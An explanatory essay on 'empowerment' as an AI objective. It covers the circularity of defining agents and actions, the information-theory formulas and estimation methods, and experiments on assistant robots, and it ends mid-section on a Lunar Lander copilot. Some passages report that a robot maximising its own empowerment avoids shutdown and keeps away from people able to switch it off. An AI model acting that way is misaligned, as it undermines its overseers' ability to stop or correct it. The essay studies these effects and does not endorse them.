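# Empowerment as a values-free objective for AI, and the circularity of defining agents and actions

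## Specifying a goal without first defining values

Empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions can affect what happens to it later. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by the University of Hertfordshire computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced it as a general measure for animals and robots. Other researchers have since proposed it as an objective for AI systems that assist people. Such an assistant tries to give a person as much influence over the future as it can, without knowing what the person wants to do with that influence. The approach is appealing because nobody has to define human values first, but somebody still has to say who the agent is and which events count as its actions, and the usual explanations of "agent" and "action" lead back to goals and values.

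A designer who wants a machine to serve people has to specify what serving them means. For example, a household robot might look after an elderly woman who uses an electric wheelchair. The goal "keep her safe" is too vague to program, but a precise substitute can go badly wrong. If the robot earns a point for every hour she goes without a fall, it gets the most points if she never tries to stand up.

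### Agents, environments and the loop between them

Researchers call such a robot an agent, which for now means anything that takes in information and does things in response. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. Its observation is the set of signals reaching its cameras and microphones at a given moment, and its action is the command it sends to its motors. The state is the full condition of the world at that moment, including facts the robot cannot observe, such as whether there is milk in the closed fridge. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation. A reward is a number the designer attaches to what happens, so that one policy can score higher than another. The robot and its environment form a loop in which the action changes the state, the new state produces a new observation, and the policy uses that observation to pick the next action.

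Klyubin and colleagues model the loop at each time step with a sensor, an actuator (the part that carries out actions) and "the rest of the system", which covers the surroundings and the effects of the shape of the agent's body. They stress that an agent can change the state without changing its own observations. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know about that control.

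The same terms describe the woman. Her eyes and ears supply observations, her movements are actions, and the robot is part of her environment. Proposals to build assistants around empowerment rely on this description because the goal is to increase her influence, not the robot's.

### Writing values down, or learning them

Designers traditionally state a goal as a utility function, which gives each situation a number, higher for better situations. Klyubin and colleagues object that designers have to build and adjust these functions case by case. A function that suits one machine and task rarely suits another, since someone must first translate the new task into numbers. Living things face a similar problem. A simple, universal mechanism keeps bodily variables such as temperature and sugar level within limits, but evolution has selected different variables for different groups of organisms.

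A second approach has the machine learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour sensible. In an assistance game, the system starts uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it through interaction. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that assistance games require a true utility function to exist and to be identifiable from the evidence. The paper cites earlier arguments that human goals change and that no amount of observation can uniquely identify them.

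An example shows the reason for the second complaint. Suppose the woman's arm rises towards a lamp switch and the lamp comes on. She may have wanted light, or she may have wanted to call the robot and mistaken the lamp switch for the call button. Each account pairs a goal with a degree of competence, and both fit what the robot saw. To choose between them, the robot needs a prior assumption about how well she pursues her goals.

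That problem presupposes that someone has interpreted the robot's camera footage before any learning starts. The camera records moving surfaces, and someone has to mark one of them as the woman's arm and its movement as a choice. If a carer lifts the same arm to get it into a sleeve, the movement carries no information about what the woman prefers, though it may look much the same on film.

Even real choices can be misleading evidence of a person's values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI assistants, counts acting out of line with one's own values as a form of disempowerment. A system that inferred people's values from such actions would learn the wrong ones.

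The essay *Ah Motiva 2* concludes that human values, at least at present, are spread through many parts of a mind, so an observer also cannot look them up in one place. Its example is someone reaching for blueberries. The nerve circuits that steer the hand suit that particular hand, and the visual system has become quick to pick out blueberries because the person likes them. Even a preference stored deeper in the brain would depend on these systems, because a person has to know what blueberries are to value them, and that knowledge came from handling and seeing them. If values are spread out in this way, a clean division between what a person wants and the means by which the person acts is partly imposed by the observer.

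### The circularity

These difficulties have a common source, which comes out when one tries to define the terms. With the arm and the lamp as the example, the circularity has three links:

1. Values belong to agents, and observers read them from the agents' actions. The robot concludes that the woman wants light because she reached for the switch.
2. A thing counts as an agent partly because it pursues goals. The robot treats the woman as an agent, and the curtain stirring in the draught as part of the furniture, because her movements make sense as attempts to get something.
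3. A movement counts as an action only if an agent made it. Reaching for the switch is something the woman does; her arm going up in a spasm is something that happens to her.

The link from actions to values is clearest in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which describes an agent by its beliefs and preferences. In the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, one speaker complains that people often misuse the theory by inferring preferences from an agent's choices, forgetting that they did so, and then using those preferences to explain the same choices.

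The usual starting point for connecting agents to goals is the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, which defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. On what the entry calls the standard conception, which goes back to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, to act is to do something that is intentional under some description, and explaining an intentional action normally means giving the agent's goal or intention. In *Agents*, the computer scientist John Sowa tries to write definitions that a computer could use and finds that they are circular. He proposes that an agent is an animate entity that can do something on purpose, and that a purpose is an intention of some agent. He finds the same circularity between "agent" and "action", since an action is an event that some animate being initiates or carries out.

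To distinguish actions from movements, Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on action. One answer is that an action must have some norm or value of the person behind it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support human agency, draws on a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues, who use this requirement to explain why the spasms of Parkinson's disease move a person's body but don't involve agency. The requirement shortens the circle to two steps, because observers infer values from actions and identify actions by the values behind them.

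According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. This loosens the link between agency and goals, but actions still depend on an agent's power to initiate them. Defining "agent" as anything that affects something else would remove the circularity, but the word would no longer be useful, because the curtain and the lamp would be agents too and the robot would have no ground for serving the woman instead of them. A more promising revision allows that simple organisms may be agents without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. But Barandiaran and colleagues, whose "minimal agency" the encyclopedia gives as an example, still require a norm behind each action, so removing desires from the definition does not necessarily remove everything that resembles a value.

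### Circles that fix their terms and circles that do not

Circular definitions are not always a problem. The online essay *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* illustrates this with pairs of equations. If x is defined as y − 1 and y as half of x, each definition uses the other, but together they fix x at −2 and y at −1. If x is defined as y − 1 and y as x + 1, the two equations are equivalent, so x could be any number. Similarly, defining a big dog as one that isn't small, and a small dog as one that isn't big, doesn't settle which dogs are big.

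Some circular procedures work well in practice. A common method for sorting data into clusters assigns each data point to the cluster it fits best, recalculates each cluster's features from the points now in it, and repeats. This is circular because a cluster's features depend on which points belong to it, which in turn depends on the clusters' features. But the data points stay fixed, and for almost any data set they limit the answer to one or a few solutions. Sowa also accepts circularity in the basic concepts of science. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration can serve as a definition of force or of mass, and this causes no problems for physics. In his view, the fundamental terms of any subject get their meaning jointly from the laws that connect them.

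A circular definition can also decide most cases but not all of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth define a property G that a thing has if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and has G, or if it is Aristotle and lacks G. Socrates has G, and everyone other than these three lacks it. Plato can have G or lack it without contradiction, but either assumption about Aristotle is contradictory, because supposing that he has G implies that he lacks it, and supposing that he lacks it implies that he has it.

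Value, agent and action seem closer to this mixed case than to that of the landlord's dogs. Almost everyone would agree that the woman is an agent and the curtain is not. But the three links alone do not determine whether the agent to be served is the woman, the woman together with her wheelchair, or the woman together with a daughter who makes most of her decisions. For each candidate, some set of goals and actions satisfies all three links. Recorded movements could in principle constrain the choice, as data points do in clustering, but the lamp example showed that the same recording fits more than one interpretation. Making the circularity harmless would require a further constraint that is strong enough to choose among the candidates and is stated without using the words "value", "agent" or "action".

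### What "values-free" means

Klyubin and colleagues arrived at empowerment by looking for what particular goals have in common. A bacterium does better where sugar is concentrated, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money. None of these would work as a universal goal, but each increases what the organism can do. Players of the board game Othello similarly began to value "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, as a rough guide to who is better placed. Counting moves is too crude in general, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Empowerment therefore uses the probabilities that connect actions with outcomes to measure how much an agent's choice of action could change what it later perceives.

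Empowerment can be calculated without knowing what the agent will choose. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will", one that can perform any sequence of actions whatever it has just sensed, and ask how much influence such an agent would have. For the woman, this means asking what she could bring about by reaching for the switch, calling out or driving into the next room, without asking which she would prefer or why. This removes one of the three links, the inference from actions to values. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that much of what people value grows out of a drive for empowerment, so a safe AI can empower people without a detailed model of their values.

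An objective is values-free in this narrow sense if it needs no list of goals, preferences or rewards as an input. Somebody still has to make the value judgements that a person's influence over the future is worth increasing, and that the woman's influence should be increased rather than the cat's.

Some definitions of "empowerment" do depend on values. *Who's in Charge?* counts people as empowered when they see their situation accurately and act in line with their own values, so a person who loses a skill by leaving work to an AI has not necessarily lost any empowerment. Under a measure based on what the person can do, this would normally count as a loss. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which presents a method for training language model assistants, falls between these two approaches. It describes empowerment as the ability to bring about *desired* changes, which sounds like a reference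 to values, but the training method needs only examples of text that people have written and no separate statement of what they wanted.

Heitzig and Potham design a robot that has no data on what anyone currently wants and doesn't try to estimate it. Their model also has no external rewards. The robot still has a model of how a person would act for each goal they might have, and a world model that gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Heitzig and Potham think the original measure of empowerment captures too little of people's capability to attain goals, so they replace it with one that adds up a person's chances of reaching many possible goals. They suggest drawing these possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This excludes the individual's wishes from the calculation but includes statistical information about what people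 tend to want, so the objective is values-free only in a weaker sense.

The paper's working hypothesis is that an AI can be both safe and useful without knowing people's actual goals. The paper supports this with proofs and stylised situations, and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. From the start, the model includes the humans and the set of actions open to each of them in each state. A designer applying it to the household robot would have to enter the woman as one of the humans, and reaching for the switch as one of her actions, before the robot could calculate anything.

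## How empowerment is defined and calculated

Once a designer has specified the agent and its actions, the rest of the definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through its senses, with more or less distortion from the world in between. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel between the agent's actions and its senses.

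### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose the woman in the wheelchair has a call button with a loose contact. She hears the bell half the time when she presses the button and never when she leaves it alone. These probabilities form an action channel, written p(y|x), which gives the probability of outcome y given action x.

To say how much her choice determines what she hears, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a variable, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is zero bits when the outcome is certain, one bit for a fair coin toss and two bits for four equally likely outcomes. Mutual information is how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

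I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the action. If the woman presses the button half the time, the bell rings a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.811 bits. Someone who knows that she left the button alone has no uncertainty, and someone who knows that she pressed it has one bit, so the average is 0.5 bits. Subtracting this from 0.811 gives the 0.311 bits of information that her action carries about the outcome.

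The channel carries slightly more information if she presses less often. If she presses 40% of the time, the bell rings 20% of the time and its entropy is 0.722 bits. Knowing whether she pressed still leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the bell, so the channel carries the difference, 0.322 bits. This is the maximum, and it requires pressing less than half the time because pressing is the less reliable of her two signals.

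Channel capacity is the maximum of I(X; Y) over all ways of choosing the input. It depends on the channel, not on how the sender uses it. A woman who never presses the button transmits nothing, but her button still has a capacity of 0.322 bits.

The maximisation makes a bigger difference when many actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly, it ends up in the same state 99% of the time, and its actions carry about 0.08 bits of information about the resulting state. Choosing the last action half the time raises this to one bit, the maximum for two distinguishable outcomes.

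### The 2005 definition

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, their other 2005 paper on the subject, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv apply channel capacity to the loop formed by an agent's sensor (S), its actuator (A) and the rest of the system (R). At each time step, the sensor reading depends on R, and the action depends on the sensor reading. The next state of R depends on the action and on R's previous state. An action can therefore affect the agent's later sensor readings only through R, so the model has to include R even though the agent never observes it directly.

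They define n-step empowerment as

E = max I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the maximum runs over all distributions p(a) of action sequences. Written out in full, it is

E = max Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / Σ p(a′) p(s|a′) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the time step at which the agent starts to act, and n is the horizon, the number of time steps between the first action and the outcome.
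- Aₜⁿ is the whole sequence of n actions, from Aₜ to Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁, which the definition treats as a single signal. The letter a stands for one particular sequence, such as "press, wait, press".
- Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps after the start, and s is one particular reading.
- p(s|a) is the action channel, the probability that sequence a leads to reading s.
- p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a. The maximisation varies this and nothing else.
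- The sum under the fraction line runs over all sequences a′ and gives the overall probability of reading s under the chosen mix. The outer sum runs over every pair of a sequence and a reading.

Empowerment is zero if every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of sensor readings. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not adjust it based on what it observes along the way.

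The channel has to describe what the actions cause, not what usually accompanies them. If the woman pulls up her blanket on cold evenings, and a thermostat switches on the heating on the same evenings, the blanket would predict the heating in recorded data without affecting it. The definition avoids this error by cutting the link from sensor to actuator, so that the agent's choice no longer depends on the cold. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, treat this as an intervention in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, which means setting a variable from outside a causal model, regardless of what would normally determine it. They accept observed data as a substitute only if one can rule out both a common cause of action and outcome and any influence of the outcome on the action.

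The designer also has to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling of the moving hand also counts. They define results by what the agent itself perceives, and for simplicity they use a single sensor reading at the end. They also allow other choices, such as the full series of readings or the agent's memory. Many later papers replace the sensor reading with the state of the world.

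The channel can change with the situation, too. Suppose a switch toggles a lamp between on and off. On any given evening, the woman can leave the lamp as it is or change it, which gives her one bit. But a calculation that pools equal numbers of evenings when the lamp starts on and evenings when it starts off gives zero, because the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not she touches the switch. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish the value for a known state from the value for an agent with no information about the state, and they cite a proof that the second cannot exceed the average of the first.

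### Open grids, boxes and mazes

If each action has one certain result, the action sequence determines the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero. The best mix of action sequences then makes every reachable outcome equally likely, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can reach and tell apart.

Klyubin and colleagues first calculated empowerment on an infinite square grid. Their agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂(2n² + 2n + 1). That gives five cells and 2.32 bits for one step, 13 cells and 3.70 bits for two, and 61 cells and 5.93 bits for five. The agent has 3,125 different five-step sequences, but most end in the same cell as many others.

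The researchers then put a box on the grid and varied two things: whether the agent could push it, and whether the agent's sensor included its position. The five-step values, in bits, were:

| | Agent does not perceive the box | Agent perceives the box |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Pushable box | 5.93 everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A stationary box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks the agent's movement. Right beside the box, the agent can reach 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the cell under the box and the two farthest cells straight behind it, which are now too far to reach by going around. Perceiving the box makes no difference, since the agent cannot move the box.

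A pushable box raises empowerment nearby because the agent can produce different combinations of its own position and the box's, up to about 221. An agent that cannot perceive the box can push it in the same way but gains no empowerment. The ability to push the box therefore adds as much as 1.86 bits or nothing, depending on whether the designer includes the box in the agent's sensor.

In a second experiment, the agent moved through a maze of 100 cells. With a one-step horizon, empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in the open. With a ten-step horizon, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or from about 23 reachable cells to 85. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, so a calculation limited to ten steps identified places that were central to the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows in general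 when this holds, because something just beyond the horizon can completely change the result.

Lengthening the horizon does not by itself solve that problem. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps the agent can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

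### Finding the best mix of actions

Counting outcomes is not enough when actions have uncertain results, as with the faulty call button. The standard method for such cases is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published in 1972. It starts with a guess about the best mix of actions and improves it in rounds:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out p(s), the overall probability of each outcome under the current mix.
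3. For each sequence, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. This is large if the sequence leads to outcomes that are otherwise rare.
4. Average d(a) over the current mix. The result is the mutual information for that mix, and the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
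6. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold.

For the call button, the first round starts with a 50% chance of pressing. The value of d is 0.415 for leaving the button alone and 0.208 for pressing it, and their average is 0.311 bits. Step 5 lowers the chance of pressing to 46.4%, and the next estimate is 0.317 bits. Further rounds bring the chance of pressing closer to 40% and the estimate closer to 0.322 bits. At exactly 40%, both actions have the same d, so reweighting them changes nothing.

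The algorithm can reduce an action's probability to almost zero, but it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, so it never adds an action that the designer left out.

The main obstacle is the number of action sequences. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for each sequence, and if the outcomes are camera images, there are too many of those to list as well. In a deterministic maze, a program can avoid listing every sequence by tracking the reachable cells, but with noise it needs the full distributions. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut by Anthony and colleagues, who keep only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extend those from the points where they end. This makes longer horizons feasible, but the result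 is an approximation, since a discarded sequence might have led somewhere useful later.

### Continuous movement

A real wheelchair can stop at any point on the floor, not just in one of 61 cells. Without noise, this makes empowerment infinite, because every tiny change in the push on the joystick would produce a slightly different position, and a perfectly precise sensor could distinguish them all. Real motors and sensors are noisy, but a simulation often isn't, so its designer has to add noise.

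Dividing the floor into cells can distort the calculated empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the calculation rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent has the same options at 1.0 and 1.5, but it seems to have more at 1.5 because a single step from there can change the rounded position. If the cells are too small and there are too few samples, every action seems to have a unique result, and the calculated empowerment reaches its maximum everywhere.

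Jung and colleagues keep a short list of actions but let the states vary continuously instead of dividing them into cells. They assume each action sequence leads to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of final states, draw random samples from it, and use the samples to estimate d(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, so the horizon has to stay short.

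Researchers tested empowerment on standard control engineering problems by having a simulated machine take, at each step, the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. A pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly swung back and forth until it had enough speed to rise upright, then balanced there. It did this almost as efficiently as a controller designed for the task. A bicycle stayed up from a wide range of starting angles, though not all, and the acrobot, a two-part arm that swings like a gymnast on a bar, reached a handstand and held it. In another pendulum test, the system had to learn the effects of its actions from experience instead of being given the correct probabilities.

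These calculations used no reward, but the researchers set them up partly using their knowledge of the desired result. They looked informally for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. They also tuned the noise level by trial and error, because every action seemed to have a distinct result when there was too little noise and all actions looked alike when there was too much. For the acrobot, they supplied a "balance" action that they had already calculated for the handstand position. The experiments are good evidence that states with high empowerment often coincide with those an engineer would choose as goals, but weaker evidence that a designer with no goal in mind would have arrived at the same behaviour.

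Salge and colleagues describe a faster method that treats the sensor reading as a linear function of the action plus Gaussian noise. The method requires a limit on the strength of actions, and that limit can change which states have the most empowerment. In their pendulum example, empowerment with a weak motor was highest near the upright position. With a strong motor, the pendulum could stay hanging at the bottom, since the motor had enough force to move it anywhere from there.

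### Learning to guess the action from its result

The methods so far need a model that gives the probability of each outcome. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without one. They use the fact that mutual information is symmetric. Instead of asking how well the action predicts the outcome, one can ask how well the outcome reveals the action:

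I(A; S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′, s)

Here s is the starting state and S′ the final state. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the action sequence once both states are known. Mohamed and Rezende estimate it by training a neural network, the decoder, to infer the actions from the two states. An imperfect decoder can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information, which becomes exact when the decoder is ideal.

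In the call button example, a poor decoder can lower the estimate by nearly half. Suppose the woman presses the button 40% of the time. When the bell rings, an ideal decoder assigns a 100% probability that she pressed it. When the bell doesn't ring, it assigns a 25% probability that she pressed it and the contact failed. This yields the correct 0.322 bits. A cruder decoder that instead assigns a 50% probability to a press when the bell doesn't ring yields only 0.171 bits.

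Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the system tries out action sequences, records where they lead, and trains the decoder to recover each sequence from its starting and ending states. In the second, it gives more weight to sequences that the decoder can identify, much as Blahut–Arimoto gives more weight to sequences with distinctive outcomes. Another network learns to estimate empowerment directly from the current state, so the system does not have to repeat the whole calculation each time.

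According to Mohamed and Rezende, the resulting behaviour matched that of the exact calculation on problems small enough for both, and the method also worked on raw images. But a low estimate may mean either that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is bad at recognising it. Using the estimate to control a machine also requires learning a policy. According to *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), such a system has to learn three distributions together: the decoder, the mix of actions it tries out, and the policy it actually follows.

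### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

A language-model agent is an AI system that reads text and acts by writing text, for example to operate a web browser. The methods above work poorly for such agents, partly because text can describe the same situation in many ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, present an estimator for these agents called EELMA, which first appeared in 2025. They want to measure how capable an agent is without writing a test for every task.

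They change the definition as well as the method. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the agent's next action and a later state, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The agent chooses its actions as it normally would, rather than in whatever way would maximise the mutual information. The measure therefore reflects how the agent uses its options, not their full extent. An agent that always did the same thing in a given situation would score zero, however many other actions were open to it.

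EELMA starts from records of agents at work. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. The system then learns to distinguish the observation that came later in a record from observations taken from other records. It does this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well. The estimate of the action's influence is how much the system's scores improve when it is given the action.

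Song and colleagues checked the estimator, EELMA, on text versions of two small problems where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The problems were a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA ranked states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, the direct calculation became much less accurate because it counted each wording as a separate state, while EELMA stayed largely accurate.

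An earlier version of the paper reports that agents that reasoned step by step before acting had higher effective empowerment, 0.19 bits compared with 0.01 on the grid and 0.29 compared with 0.09 on the Tower of Hanoi. It also compares three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3, on four groups of web-browsing tasks. In every group except shopping, estimated empowerment correlated with a score that rewards quick success, but correlations across only three models are weak evidence. On the Reddit tasks, o3 succeeded most often, in 17% of attempts, yet had the lowest estimated empowerment of the three.

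The earlier version also describes a test in which the agent had to find a username and password and log in. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something important. But by their definition an action's score cannot be negative, so the second figure must contain some estimation error. They acknowledge that such errors could arise because EELMA subtracts one learned score from another, and the errors in the two may not cancel when training data is limited. The comparison between valid and invalid logins may still be sound, but the estimates are not reliable measurements in bits.

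### What someone has to supply

The maximisation finds the best mix of actions by itself, although effective empowerment needs records of the agent's actual behaviour instead. Before a household robot could calculate the woman's empowerment, someone would have to supply:

1. An agent boundary, which divides the variables in the robot's model into those of the woman and those of her environment, and says which of hers make up the sensor and the actuator. The formula does not test whether this division is a sensible one.
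2. A list of her possible actions, including how long each one lasts. "Reach for the switch" could be a single action or a hundred small muscle movements.
3. The outcome to measure, such as what she perceives or where things are in the room, and how different two outcomes must be to count separately.
4. The horizon. Ten seconds might cover switching on a lamp, while getting to the shops and back might take two hours.
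5. The starting state, or a set of starting states with their probabilities.
6. The action channel, in the form of known probabilities, a learned model, or enough examples of what follows when she acts.
7. For continuous movement, an amount of noise and a limit on how strong her actions can be.

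## Machines that maximise a person's empowerment

The simulated pendulum and bicycle raised their own empowerment. A household robot built on the same principle would do the same, staying on open floor and away from anyone able to switch it off. A designer can turn it into an assistant by changing whose actions and senses go into the formula. A now stands for the woman's actions and S for what she perceives, and the robot becomes part of R, the rest of the system. The robot predicts the state each of its actions would lead to, calculates the woman's empowerment in each state, and takes the action that gives the highest value.

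Suppose a robot maximises the empowerment of a woman who uses a wheelchair. She can reach eight places in the living room, and a door too heavy for her to open leads to a kitchen with eight more. If her wheelchair always goes where she steers it, her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Opening the door would raise it to 4 bits, while parking the robot on one of the eight places with the door closed would lower it to 2.81 bits. The robot therefore opens the door and stays out of her way, without any information about whether she wants to go to the kitchen.

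An option can count towards a person's empowerment even if she never uses it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. Being able to jump may add to its empowerment, but if the fall would break the agent, it would lose that empowerment by jumping, so it stays where it is.

It is harder for a robot to calculate a person's empowerment than its own. The robot can learn its own action channel by sending commands to its motors and recording what its sensors pick up. It can't send commands to a person's muscles or read the signals from their eyes, so it needs a model of what that person can do and perceive.

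### Asimov's laws as three channels

Salge and Polani wanted general guidelines for robots that do not depend on understanding language. Their starting point was the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second tells it to obey people's orders, and the third to protect its own existence, as long as neither conflicts with an earlier law. A robot cannot apply these rules without knowing what "harm" means, which even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani therefore match each law to a channel whose capacity the robot can calculate:

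| Asimov's law | What the robot maximises | Channel | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: do no harm | Human empowerment | From the person's actions to the person's senses | Keep out of the way, remove obstacles and threats |
| Second: obey | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to the robot's sensors | Stay within the person's influence and respond predictably |
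| Third: protect yourself | Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | Avoid damage, traps and shutdown |

They do not claim that these quantities reproduce the laws or are a complete ethics. A robot would use them alongside its main job, for example to choose between equally good ways of doing it.

The second match is the loosest. A person can influence the robot directly by pushing it, or indirectly if it sees her gesture and responds. Consistent responses raise the capacity of the channel, and she can learn to use them as commands. But the calculation doesn't depend on which response follows which gesture, so a robot that always rolled away when she beckoned could score as well as one that always came.

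Much of the evidence is maps of simulated rooms, which show how each quantity varies with the robot's position. In one room, a laser blocks the person's way but cannot hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest where the robot's body blocks the beam and lets the person through. It is low right beside the person, where the robot is in the way. Far away the map is flat, because the robot's exact position there makes no difference to what the person can do. The measure therefore gives a distant robot no reason to come closer.

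Another simulation adds a safety mechanism that shuts the robot down whenever it is too close to the person. The robot's own empowerment is zero within that distance and starts to fall just outside it. Transfer empowerment is higher just outside that distance, because the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from this area, while one that maximised transfer empowerment would stay close enough for the person to shut it down. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable, such as the robot's position, is a limited resource, so when one party gains control, the other loses it.

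Salge and Polani also describe earlier work by Guckelsberger and colleagues on a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. The companion avoided the player's line of fire because its model treated every move by the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers reduced this avoidance by adding the assumption that the player would not kill it. In another scene, enemies threatened both characters, and the companion maximised a weighted sum of the different kinds of empowerment. It first escaped its own death, then rescued the player, who had meanwhile suffered minor damage. This breaks the order of Asimov's laws, though Salge and Polani suggest that a player may prefer losing a little health to losing a companion.

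Strictly ranking the three quantities would not work well anyway. The robot can nearly always find some action that raises human empowerment slightly, so it would rarely act on the other two. Salge and Polani conjecture, but do not test in their simulations, that a long enough horizon would make a separate weighting unnecessary, because a robot that breaks down or drifts out of reach cannot help the person later.

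The researchers admit several other limits. A robot with a short planning horizon might stop a bullet, but it could not take account of rules that restrict people now to prevent damage later, such as environmental laws. The calculation also fixes each action sequence in advance, so it leaves out how people and robots react to each other as they act. And the results depend on the choice of sensors. If the person and the robot both perceived everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be equal, and the difference between the first two laws would disappear. The two quantities differ in the room simulations because the researchers let the person and the robot each sense only their own position.

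### Moving blocks without knowing the goal

The simulations had no rival method to beat and no human participants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", supplied both. Their assistant maximises

R = R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is a weight the designer chooses.

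In the first task, a simulated person heads for a goal on a grid but starts out trapped by blocks too heavy to move. The assistant can move the blocks and sees everything except the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 random trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The rival method keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities as the person moves. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each version, with these success rates and average numbers of steps in the successful trials:

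| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Goal inference, true goal missing from two candidates | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
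| Told the true goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress. An assistant maximising empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the way. But from the centre of the grid, people whose assistant ignored their goals took almost twice as many steps as those whose assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the list is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods.

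### The copilot that would not land

Their second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot with the same controls could override the player's commands. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. From each state, the program simulated ten random trajectories and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied.

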